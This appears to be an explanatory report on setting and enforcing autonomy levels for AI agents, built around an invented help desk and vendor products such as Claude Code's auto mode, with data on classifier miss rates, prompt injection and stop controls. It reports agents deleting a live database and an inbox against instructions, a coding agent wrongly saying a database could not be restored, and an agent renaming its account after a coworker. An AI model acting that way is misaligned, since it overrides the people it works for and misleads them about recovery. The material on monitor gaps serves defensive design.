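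The proposal is useful because it ties each level to one version of an agent in one setting. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside newer ones because the newer models could break an agent's established workflow. But a single maximum level for the whole agent is too coarse for a help desk. A certificate that allows an agent to operate with an approver doesn't guarantee that the agent will pause before deleting an account, unless the certificate also lists the actions that need approval.

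### Settings in commercial products

Most of the products below offer a simple choice between having an agent ask for approval and letting it act on its own. ServiceNow, for example, lets a company run an agent in supervised or autonomous mode. Its *Use an AI agent action* gives the example of an agent that writes up how staff resolved an incident. In supervised mode, the automated process pauses until a support staff member reviews the agent's conversation. After approval, the process uses the agent's output for further tasks, such as sending email notifications, so the reviewer's decision affects those tasks as well as the text.

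The same product shows why a single label is unreliable. *AI Agents*, the AI Agent Index's entry on ServiceNow's product, assigns it two levels. The person designing an agent is at level 1, with full control over the design, and the resulting agent is at level 4, because it seeks approval to continue. But the designer also sets the execution mode, and an agent in autonomous mode need not seek that approval. A buyer who reads only "level 4" doesn't know which mode the agent will run in.

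Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two forms of human validation. In one, the agent presents an action and its details, and a person confirms or refuses it. In the other, the agent returns the proposed action to the company's own application, where a person can change the details before the application carries it out. If the agent proposes a refund of $80 where $8 is due, a reviewer who can only confirm or refuse has to refuse it and deal with the case again, while a reviewer who can edit the details can correct the amount. With either form, the company has to decide who will be asked to review the action.

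Microsoft sells an agent that looks after systems in its Azure cloud. The company suggests review mode for incidents in live systems and for security alerts, and autonomous mode for daily health checks, cost reports and incidents in test systems. It advises customers to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to autonomous mode.

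In review mode, this agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Before restarting a slow application, for example, it shows an administrator the proposed action, a warning about brief downtime, and buttons to approve or deny it. According to Microsoft, the agent takes other actions without approval, such as sending emails, posting to the company chat or querying outside data sources, based on its own reasoning and the customer's instructions. That division may suit a team that maintains servers, but in an office it would leave some of the riskiest actions, such as emails to customers, without review. A company that wants to approve those too can set a separate rule for each tool, with the options "allow, ask, or deny".

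The customer service supplier Trengo takes the opposite approach and uses one setting for all actions. In its supervised mode, a person must approve every reply and every action, including labelling and closing a conversation. The mode is a 30-day trial, after which the agent stops drafting unless the customer takes a further step, such as switching on "Autopilot". Approving every label takes up reviewers' attention, although anyone could correct a wrong label in seconds. The trial also doesn't suit a company that wants to keep approving refunds permanently.

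### How much autonomy working agents had in 2025

The study by Pan and colleagues is still the best evidence of what builders have allowed agents to do, since vendors' settings show only what a company could allow. The study covers 86 deployed systems, drawn from 306 survey responses. Some of these systems are pilots, and the results come from smaller groups because every question was optional.

Only 60 teams reported how many steps their agents took before a person intervened. Of these, 68% said at most ten, and 47% said fewer than five. The number of steps is a rough measure of autonomy, because one step may read a help article and another may delete an account. In the run that Wang and colleagues retold, an agent took 98 actions and renamed its own account after a colleague. Only the renaming and a message to the wrong person changed anything outside the agent. A ten-step limit treats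 all 98 actions alike, whereas a level set for each action can let the agent read freely and stop it from renaming anything.

Of the 31 teams that answered Pan and colleagues' question about evaluation methods, 74% said they use human evaluation. The paper also reports this as the share of systems that depend primarily on human evaluation, but teams could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many rely on it most. Even if these teams' systems were a random sample of all such systems, the true share using human evaluation could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. "Evaluation" also includes experts helping to test an agent during development, so the figure doesn't show that a person approves the actions of three-quarters of working agents.

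In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, people had set the agent's steps and their order beforehand. For example, an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It does each step by itself but can't reorder them. Only one of the 20 agents explored freely, and it did so in an isolated environment where automated tests checked its work. One agent that investigates faults could read live systems and write reports for engineers, but couldn't change anything. In another case, engineers carried out what the agent recommended, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

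Some teams used a second model to score the agent's confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the responses with low scores, and people also checked a random share of those with high scores. This sets the level of autonomy separately for each response. The random checks matter because the second model can give a wrong response a high score.

Even under such tight limits, an agent can work overnight, preparing what a person finishes in the morning. Teams may have loosened the limits since 2025, as models have improved a great deal.

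### Levels for the invented help desk

The ten older levels suit single actions better than the five roles do, because the roles describe a user's relationship to an agent as a whole. The company in the invented example might start with these settings.

| Action (invented) | Starting level | Evidence for raising it | Evidence for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a ticket | 7: the agent acts and reports, and a person checks a sample | None needed; the sample can shrink if errors stay rare | Urgent tickets end up in a slow queue |
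| Reset a password | 7 for ordinary accounts, 5 for administrators' accounts | For administrators: the agent refuses impostors in tests built around their accounts | One real break-in, or a trick that the tests didn't include |
| Grant access | 5: a person approves | About 300 error-free cases of one standard kind of access | People receive access that their jobs don't require |
| Issue a refund | 5: a person approves | For small refunds, the check costs more than it saves | Errors become more frequent or more expensive, or customers split their claims |
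| Delete an account | 4: the agent recommends, and a person decides and deletes | Staff gain a reliable way to restore the account | The agent recommends deleting the wrong account |

Classification can start at level 7 because staff can correct a wrong label in seconds. The sample should still include tickets marked as low priority, since a serious fault given that label by mistake could otherwise wait for days.

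Ordinary password resets can start at level 7 once the agent has passed the impostor tests, which put the expected loss from break-ins below 20 cents per reset. If a break-in to an administrator's account cost $2 million instead of $20,000, the same failure rate would put the expected loss at up to $20 per reset. A $1 check is cheap by comparison, though somebody has to be on call to make it.

Refunds can wait for a reviewer, since most customers lose little if the money arrives in the morning. The size of the refund determines whether a check is worth its cost. If the agent gets 3% of refunds wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, a $1 check pays for itself only when the average overpayment exceeds about $67 (1 ÷ 0.015). An overpayment can't exceed the refund, so on these figures the company loses money by checking refunds below $67. It could let the agent pay those and report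 them, provided that small refunds don't go wrong more often than large ones.

Access requests need finer categories. Staff can withdraw access later, but by then someone may have read a salary file. The company might let the agent grant the standard access that comes with each job and keep all other requests at level 5. If half of the 60 nightly requests are standard, a shadow run can collect 300 standard cases in ten nights.

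No realistic number of trial cases would justify automatic deletion. With one or two deletions a week, 300 cases would take between three and six years. The company would do better to have the agent suspend the account, which staff can reverse, and have a person delete it later.

For the same reason, the company should base the observation period on the number of cases rather than on the two to four weeks Microsoft advises. In four weeks, this help desk sees 1,176 refund queries but perhaps six deletions. Consistent approval is also weaker evidence than a shadow run in which staff worked out their own answers, because reviewers who approve everything without looking would give even a poor agent a perfect record.

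Lowering an action's level of autonomy should take much less evidence than raising it. The impostor tests suggested a rate of fewer than one break-in per 100,000 resets. At that rate, the probability of a break-in among the first month's 2,700 resets is less than 3%. If one happens anyway, the tests probably missed something, and the company should require approval again until it knows what.

### When nobody can fill the role

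Under these settings the agent finishes about 90 tickets a night, down from 186 when it could also grant access and pay refunds. Up to 110 tickets are waiting for approval at eight o'clock. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take three hours and 40 minutes. A supervisor with one free hour has 33 seconds for each, so although the supervisor is still the approver, they can do little more than glance at each ticket.

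Besides having enough time, someone who approves access to the payroll system must know who needs it, see the records that count against the request, and be free to refuse a senior manager. Microsoft lets only an agent's administrators approve its actions. This makes clear who has the authority, but an administrator doesn't necessarily know whether a refund is due. For each action at level 5, the company should specify who approves it, when that person is available, and what happens to requests at other times.

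Feng and colleagues raise the problem of "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for agents that work with an approver. They also note that if a user can let an agent do something risky with a simple approval, the risk is similar to that of an agent that needs no approval.

Setting a level for each action separately has a weakness, because harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the invented company lets its agent update contact details and send password reset links without approval. An impostor could ask the agent to change an employee's email address, then request a reset link, which would go to the new address. A customer could also split a $600 claim into ten $60 requests, each small enough for the agent to pay without approval. The company can prevent both by making the level depend on recent history. A reset would need approval if the contact details had changed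 in the past week, and a refund would need approval if the customer's total for the month exceeded the limit.

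## Limiting what the agent can do, stopping it and undoing its work

A level of autonomy takes effect only when software enforces it. If the invented help desk wants a person to approve every refund above $67, a program other than the language model has to hold those refunds until they are approved. Writing "never pay more than $67 without approval" into the agent's instructions is easier, but the model may not follow that instruction.

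### Why an instruction is not a limit

An instruction reaches the model as text, together with the ticket, the help articles and the results of earlier steps. It makes some actions less likely, but an agent whose login allows large refunds can still pay one that the instruction forbids.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It could do this because it had direct access to that database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction can delete only test data.

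In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, described a similar failure involving her email inbox. She had asked an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting emails without it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks replace older parts of their record with a summary. Yue believed that her large inbox had triggered this step and that the summary had left out her instruction. Her own posts are the main evidence for what happened and why.

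Anthropic warns of the same problem in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the manual page *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can lose a boundary that a user set in conversation when it condenses its record of that conversation. To guarantee that a boundary holds, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks a particular tool or command whatever the model decides.

But many instructions can't be turned into such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that people write in Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in controls. An automated count suggested that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and a check by human annotators indicated that this was too high. A control can block the command that publishes a file, but whether publishing it breaks the rule "never publish a secret" depends on what the file contains.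 A company can set fixed limits on tools, amounts and recipients, but it needs a person or an automated check to judge content.

### Logins, permissions and caps

The agent should have its own login rather than use an employee's. The company can then give it less access than any employee has, find its actions in the logs, and switch it off without locking out an employee. The login should have only the permissions the agent needs for its tasks. For example, an agent that sorts tickets needs to read them and change three or four fields, but it doesn't need access to the payroll system.

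Each level on the older scale corresponds to a different set of permissions. At level 4, where the agent only recommends, its login doesn't have permission to carry out the action. At level 5, a separate approval program has that permission. The agent proposes a refund, a person approves it, and the program pays exactly the amount the person saw to the recipient they saw. If the agent could change the amount after approval, the approval would not be a safeguard. At level 7, the agent can pay refunds by itself, and the payment system records them for the morning's handover report.

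The company can also limit what each tool can do. Suppose the invented help desk's reset tool accepts only an employee number and always sends the link to the address on file. An impostor's ticket can't make the tool send the link elsewhere, because the tool has no field for another address. A tool that accepts any database command would leave the choice of address to the model.

An agent often has more access than the person using it. An employee who can't open the salary table might get a salary figure by asking the agent. The tool that reads the table should therefore check both the employee's access rights and the agent's.

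Caps limit how much damage the agent can do with permissions it needs. Suppose 25 of the help desk's 42 nightly refund queries fall below $67, and the average payment is $30. An ordinary night costs $750, so a cap of $1,500 leaves room for a busy one. If the agent misreads the policy and pays every claim, or if somebody sends it hundreds of small claims, the company loses at most $1,500 before payments stop. A limit on the number of actions works the same way. With a cap of 20 deletions an hour, Yue's agent would have stopped after deleting 20 emails.

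The payment system should track the total paid by all running copies of the agent. If ten copies each keep their own count, a $1,500 cap becomes a $15,000 one. The system should also refuse to pay the same claim twice, since an agent that gets no answer to its first attempt may try again. Some products have monthly limits on the cost of running the agents, such as those Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes for a set of Anthropic's coding agents. These limits don't restrict what the agents may change.

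Allow rules, which let an action run without approval, tend to be too broad. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Another 43% had allowed programs that can run any script, which is nearly as broad. A similar office rule would let the agent "update customer records" when those records include the address that receives password reset links.

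Deny rules have the opposite weakness, because each one covers only the tools or commands it lists. If a company blocks the "delete customer" tool, the agent may still be able to empty every field in the customer's record. Removing the permission from the agent's login blocks every route, so the company should do that where it can and use deny rules for the rest.

### Isolation and logs

An isolated environment is a temporary computer, separate from the company's systems, where the agent can open attachments or run programs. If an attachment contains something harmful, the damage stays there. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, works in such an environment, which has no access to the company's network and disappears when the session ends.

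But isolation does not cover the accounts the company connects to the agent. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* points out that an isolated session can still read email and act through connected applications. If an agent sends a confidential file from a connected mailbox, isolation does not reduce the harm. The guide advises particular care when Claude operates a person's own computer by clicking and typing, because Claude can then reach files outside the folders the person has shared.

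The company also needs a log that the agent can't edit. The systems the agent uses should write the entries, and a separate system should keep a copy that the agent's login can't change or delete. Anthropic lets companies on its Team and Enterprise plans send a record of Cowork's activity to their own monitoring tools. Each entry should identify the agent by a fixed account number. In the run that Wang and colleagues retold, the agent changed its account's display name to a coworker's, so its next actions would have appeared under his name in a log that showed only display names.

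Some companies combine several of these limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes three Anthropic customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands. The software company Gusto routes its agents' connections to other systems through a layer that restricts their permissions and inspects their input. At Garner Health, an engineering manager set his agent not to send emails or chat messages without approval, because he doesn't want it to speak for him. These are a vendor's success stories, but all three customers kept fixed limits around an automated check even though they praised it.

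### Why ticket text is untrusted

A help desk agent reads text from anyone who knows the email address. That text enters the model's input alongside the company's instructions, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in an email, document or web page for the agent to read.

According to Anthropic, such an attack needs an agent that can both read material from outside the sources the company trusts and do something harmful. Removing either ability makes an attack much harder. A help desk can't easily remove either one, because its job is to read messages from strangers and act on them.

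It can separate the two. In the invented help desk, one model could read the email and fill in a short form with the type of request, the employee number and the order number. A second model, which has the tools, would receive only the form. A hostile email could still cause a wrong entry, but it couldn't pass instructions to the second model as long as the form accepts only numbers and choices from a list. However, the second model can't take the customer's explanation into account, so staff have to handle unusual requests.

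The company should also base decisions on its own records wherever possible. If a customer claims in a ticket to have paid twice, the agent should pay a refund only if the payment system shows two payments and no earlier refund. The same caution applies to attachments, web pages, help articles that many people can edit, and messages from trusted colleagues, who may have forwarded a stranger's text.

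Suppliers add their own defences against injected instructions. Anthropic trains its models to recognise them and scans incoming material for them. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that the company's browser agent may not take in any mode, including completing instructions from emails or web content, making purchases and permanently deleting content. Even so, Anthropic tells office users that the chance of a successful attack is not zero.

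### How one automated check works

Anthropic has described one automated check, Claude Code's auto mode, in unusual detail. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before most actions that change something. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether those actions can go ahead.

Most actions do not reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a person's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions for sensitive locations. The classifier handles most of the remaining actions, such as operating system commands, requests to websites and the use of outside services.

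The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it because they might be persuasive but false, and withholds the results that tools return because hostile text usually enters through them.

This protection withholds some information from the classifier. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding tool Cursor instead lets its classifier open files before it decides, because whether a command that runs a script is dangerous depends on the script. This lets the classifier judge more cases correctly, but it also means the classifier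 reads text that an attacker may have written.

Anthropic's classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user has authorised. If a help desk builds a similar check and passes each ticket to the agent as a user message, an impostor who requests a reset appears to have authorised it. The check should instead use the company's instructions as evidence of what is authorised, and treat the ticket as outside material.

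In the original design, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast first stage output only yes or no and erred towards blocking. If it flagged an action, a slower second stage reasoned about the same input. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

The full check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic has since moved the check to a newer model, so these rates may have changed.

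When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch. The same error could easily occur at a help desk that lets an agent handle access requests.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking a person for approval. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes.

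During an overnight run, the agent may have nobody to ask. Anthropic's original description says that Claude Code ends an unattended run at this point, but by September 2026 Anthropic's manual said that the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A company that wants the run to stop has to arrange that itself, for example by having the surrounding program hand the ticket to a person after three blocked actions.

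Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides blocks into soft and hard denials. With a soft denial, the classifier may allow a destructive action if the user has described that exact action, but a general request to tidy up isn't enough. A hard denial applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending data, such as code or passwords, to places where it shouldn't go, and a company can add its own. To carry out an action under a hard denial, the user has to leave auto mode or do it by hand.

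Even a hard denial relies on the classifier to recognise the action, so Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule for anything that must never happen. Claude Code applies deny rules before it consults the classifier. Administrators can also remove the built-in rules by mistake, because their own list of hard or soft denials replaces those rules unless it includes the marker for the defaults.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to carry on without asking clarifying questions. This is a drawback for office work, because agents on OSWorld 2.0 often failed by guessing when they should have asked.

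### Auto mode becomes the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on three subscription plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Until then, the change had mainly affected programmers.

In late November, auto mode was still becoming the default in Claude Cowork on those three plans and on Ultra, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Enterprise plans still started in manual mode, except in the browser side panel, and people who had last chosen manual mode kept it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states in a correction dated 12 November that Claude Code sessions with a person present start in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs and setups for American health data start in manual mode.

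In Cowork, each tool that connects to another application also has its own permission, and some of the names are misleading.

| Permission for the tool | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Always allow | The tool runs without a person's approval and without the automated check, unless its connector marks it as destructive |
| Needs approval | The tool runs without a person's approval unless the automated check flags the action |
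| Always ask | A person has to allow each use |
| Blocked | The tool doesn't run |

In auto mode, an administrator who wants a person to approve each email has to set the email tool to "Always ask", because "Needs approval" is not enough. Anthropic was still introducing "Always ask" in November. The setting covers only the chosen tool, so the agent may be able to reach the same information through another one. A scheduled task that asks for approval may wait for an answer or finish without the tool.

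### What the production data support

Anthropic bases its case for auto mode partly on real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm as serious as deleting records from a live database occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

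The manual sessions may have involved riskier work, so these figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and both Anthropic and some of its customers recommend manual approval for work on live systems, where severe harm is most likely. One Gusto engineer quoted by Vorwerck leaves auto mode for such work.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if the agents did just as much damage. The article doesn't give the number of sessions, and nobody reports having checked the model's grades against human ones. The comparison comes from the company that sells the product and concerns coding. It is consistent with auto mode being safer than manual approval as people typically use it, but an office can't use it to work out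 how much safer.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped most attacks in tests by outside firms, but the company commissioned those tests and published the results itself.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But he asked for more independent confirmation, and noted that auto mode's check had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test against human reviewers. He worried most about prompt injection, and doubted that any check of this kind could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions told the agent to install it. He preferred to find ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

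His preference fits office work well. A check that misses one dangerous action in ten is useful if the agent rarely attempts one and a cap limits the loss, but it is a poor defence if the agent can empty the customer database. Anthropic's engineers take a similar view of important systems. They concede that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

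Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Users will probably tolerate interruptions at that rate, but a low rate doesn't show that the check catches the actions it should, because a check that approved everything would never interrupt anyone.

### Stopping the agent

When Yue saw her emails disappearing, she sent the agent messages from her phone telling it to stop. It kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer it was on to end the program. A chat message telling an agent to stop is just another instruction. The program may not pass it to the model until the current step has finished, and the model may not follow it.

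A stop control should therefore work outside the agent. In the invented help desk, a single button could end the agent's program, disable its login and cancel its pending actions. If the button only ended the program, a scheduled task might restart it an hour later, or a second agent that the first had started might keep working. Disabling the login would also block both, as long as they use that login.

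The supervisor should be able to press the stop button from a phone. At 1,600 steps in 14 hours, the agent takes nearly two steps a minute, so in a 15-minute delay it would take about 29 more, enough to handle between three and four tickets. An agent stuck in a loop may work far faster. Since nobody is watching at 3 a.m., the company also needs automatic stops, such as when the agent reaches a cap or repeats the same action ten times in a minute. An automatic stop should alert somebody, or the remaining tickets will wait until morning without anyone knowing.

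Stopping the agent can leave work half done. For example, it may have closed an employee's old account without opening the new one. The program should keep a list of the tickets that were open at the time, so that staff can finish or reverse each one.

Products differ in what their stop commands do. In Anthropic's Claude Ship, an agent repairs proposed code changes, and a developer can stop it by writing a short command in a comment, according to Help Net Security. A buyer should ask whether ordinary software acts on such a command or stopping depends on the model, and then test the command while the agent is busy.

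### Undoing the work

An action is reversible if staff can fully undo its effects at a known cost. Companies can make many actions reversible that are not reversible by default.

Delayed sending holds outgoing messages for a set time. The help desk could hold refund explanations until 8 a.m., when somebody can read a sample, but send reset links at once because the employee is waiting. The delay helps only if a person or a program can cancel the message before it goes out. One useful rule is to continue holding all delayed messages if the agent has reached a cap.

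With soft deletion, the system hides a record but keeps it for a period such as 30 days. The agent's login should not be able to delete it permanently. Cowork asks for permission before it permanently deletes a file, although Anthropic warns that this protection doesn't apply when Claude operates the user's computer directly.

Backups cover the losses that soft deletion doesn't. The agent's login should have no access to them, because an agent that can delete both the database and its backup can cause a permanent loss. In Lemkin's case, the agent told him he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. Staff should treat what an agent says about recovery as a guess and follow their own written procedure.

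Restoring a whole database also erases the correct work done since the backup. If the help desk restored its 6 p.m. backup to reverse one wrong refund decision, it would lose the record of every other ticket from that night. Each tool should save the old value before it writes a new one, so that staff can fix a small error by reversing a single change. Claude Ship's repair agent does something similar for code by posting undo instructions with each set of changes.

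Some effects remain whatever the company restores. For example, it may be unable to recover a refund that the customer has spent. The company then needs a list of the people affected, which it can produce only if the log records the right details. Suppose somebody saves a help article with the wrong refund limit at 11 p.m., and the supervisor notices at 8:30 the next morning. Checking each refund decision takes two minutes. If the log shows which articles the agent read for each ticket, the supervisor might find that 17 of the 42 decisions relied on that article and check them in 34 minutes. Without that record, the supervisor has to spend 84 minutes checking all 42 while customers who got the wrong answer wait.

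The company should rehearse these steps before it lets the agent act without approval. Staff can run the agent on a copy of the systems, stop it halfway through a batch of tickets, restore the records and list the affected customers. If that takes a day, the company should include the day's wages in the cost of an error when it sets the agent's level of autonomy.

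## How staff come to rely on the agent

The limits a company sets on an agent before launch can loosen over the following months, because the people who supervise the agent usually also have a say in its permissions. They may check all its work at first, check less after a run of good results, and then let it do more without asking them.

### From checking every request to checking none

In the invented help desk, a person has to approve every access request. For the first week, the supervisor compares each of the 60 nightly requests with the employee's role, which takes two hours a day, and finds no mistakes. By the third week she reads only the name and the access requested. By the sixth she approves the whole list at once. Approval now delays employees without catching anything, so she asks for a rule that lets the agent grant standard access by itself. Two months later, a colleague adds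 the shared finance folder to the list of standard access, and the agent starts giving new staff access to it at 2 a.m.

Each of these decisions could seem sensible at the time. Microsoft, for example, advises customers who consistently approve a type of action to let its agent take that action on its own.

Some programmers have gone through similar stages. GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* draws on interviews with advanced users of AI tools. They began by accepting short completions of their own code, moved on to copying code from a chat, then used programming software with AI built in, and finally ran several agents at once. GitHub says they gradually became willing to delegate more. People who stopped at an earlier stage wouldn't count as advanced users, so the interviews can't show how common it is to go through all the stages.

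### When the agent's record justifies less checking

Staff are justified in relying on the agent if it has handled enough cases of the same kind, under the same conditions, and somebody has properly checked the results. They rely on it too much if they check its work less than that record warrants. The amount of checking alone doesn't show whether they rely on it too much, because the harm an error could do also matters. On the earlier figures, a supervisor can reasonably stop reading refunds below $67, but 20 successful resets of administrators' passwords would not justify leaving such resets to the agent.

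A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. If the agent handles 50 refunds and the supervisor finds no errors, she can rule out error rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but only if she would have noticed every error. If she would have noticed half of them, she can rule out only rates above about 12%. As she checks less, she also finds fewer errors, so the agent's record seems to improve even if the agent hasn't changed.

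After six weeks, the help desk's log contains 2,520 approved access requests and no complaints. Only the 420 from the first week are good evidence of the error rate, because she compared only those with people's roles. They indicate a rate below about 0.7% for the kinds of access employees requested that week, and none of them involved the finance folder.

### What the February 2026 study measured

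The most detailed figures on how users loosen their checks come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One covered whole Claude Code sessions with a user present. The other was a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

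Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

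Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as steadily growing trust, but notes that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste. The rise may also reflect differences between users, since heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

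The longest unattended runs also grew longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled. Turn length didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the rise.

Running time is a rough measure of how much an agent does alone. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses Claude Code use at other companies, found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. A help desk agent that waits all night for a customer's reply would also run for a long time while making hardly any decisions.

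Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. For example, an office agent that has mistaken an impostor for an employee doesn't recognize that it should ask.

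### Does oversight weaken, or does it move?

More automatic approval could mean that people have stopped paying attention. In Anthropic's sample of single actions, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Jellyfish Research reports that a person was active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the very longest turns, compared with 9% of the shortest nine-tenths of turns. Part of that difference arises because two minutes of typing takes up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a 90-minute one.

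Anthropic favors the explanation that users oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude rated both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded.

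Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, offers some support for the idea that people who hand over more work can have good reason to. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passed tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. "Expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone who has used the agent a lot. By this measure, a payroll clerk who is new to agents could be better placed to rely on one for a payroll task than a programmer who uses agents daily. The evidence is indirect, because a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude.

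The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it appears. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, going from five to nine interruptions per 100 turns adds only about one interruption for context or corrections. Users who switch to automatic approval also lose the chance to refuse each action before it happens. The published averages don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the same people who interrupt, so the interruptions may come mostly from users who still approve actions by hand.

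Better data could separate the two explanations:

| What to measure | If oversight is weakening | If oversight is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious errors that users stop, before and after they switch to automatic approval | Falls | Holds steady or rises |
| Time between an error and the user's intervention | Grows | Stays short enough to prevent most of the harm |
| Corrections in sessions with automatic approval | Rare | Frequent, and aimed at real errors |
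| The same users over several months, on equally difficult tasks | They look at less of the work and correct less of it | They approve fewer steps but still correct the errors that matter |

Neither company's figures fill in this table. Jellyfish Research can't tell whether a user interrupted the agent or gave it more information. A help desk could collect some of the data itself by recording why the supervisor stepped in, what the agent was about to do, and how long the error had gone unnoticed.

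Anthropic's explanation may be right about programmers, but it depends on somebody being there to interrupt the agent. At the invented help desk, nobody is watching at 02:14. If the supervisor stops approving actions there, the only oversight left is the automated checks, the agent's own decisions to escalate, and the morning review.

Anthropic also argues that users give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. It points out that only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes, while METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since one measures how long the agent runs and the other how long a person would need. METR's estimate also refers to tasks at which the model succeeds only half the time, so a company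 isn't being too cautious if it declines to leave an agent alone with them.

### Permissions that are broader than the experience behind them

Users can also stop approval requests by creating a standing rule. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had at least one rule that lets shell commands run without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can start programs and change or delete files. About 97% of this group had the very broad rules mentioned earlier, which were held by 5% and 43% of users.

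These users may not have meant to trust the agent that far. Somebody who is tired of approving the same Python script might allow all Python scripts, because that rule is shorter to write and never needs updating. The agent can then run anything it can write in Python, even though the user only has experience with one script. Similarly, a supervisor's experience with the agent correcting phone numbers doesn't justify letting it change everything in a customer's record.

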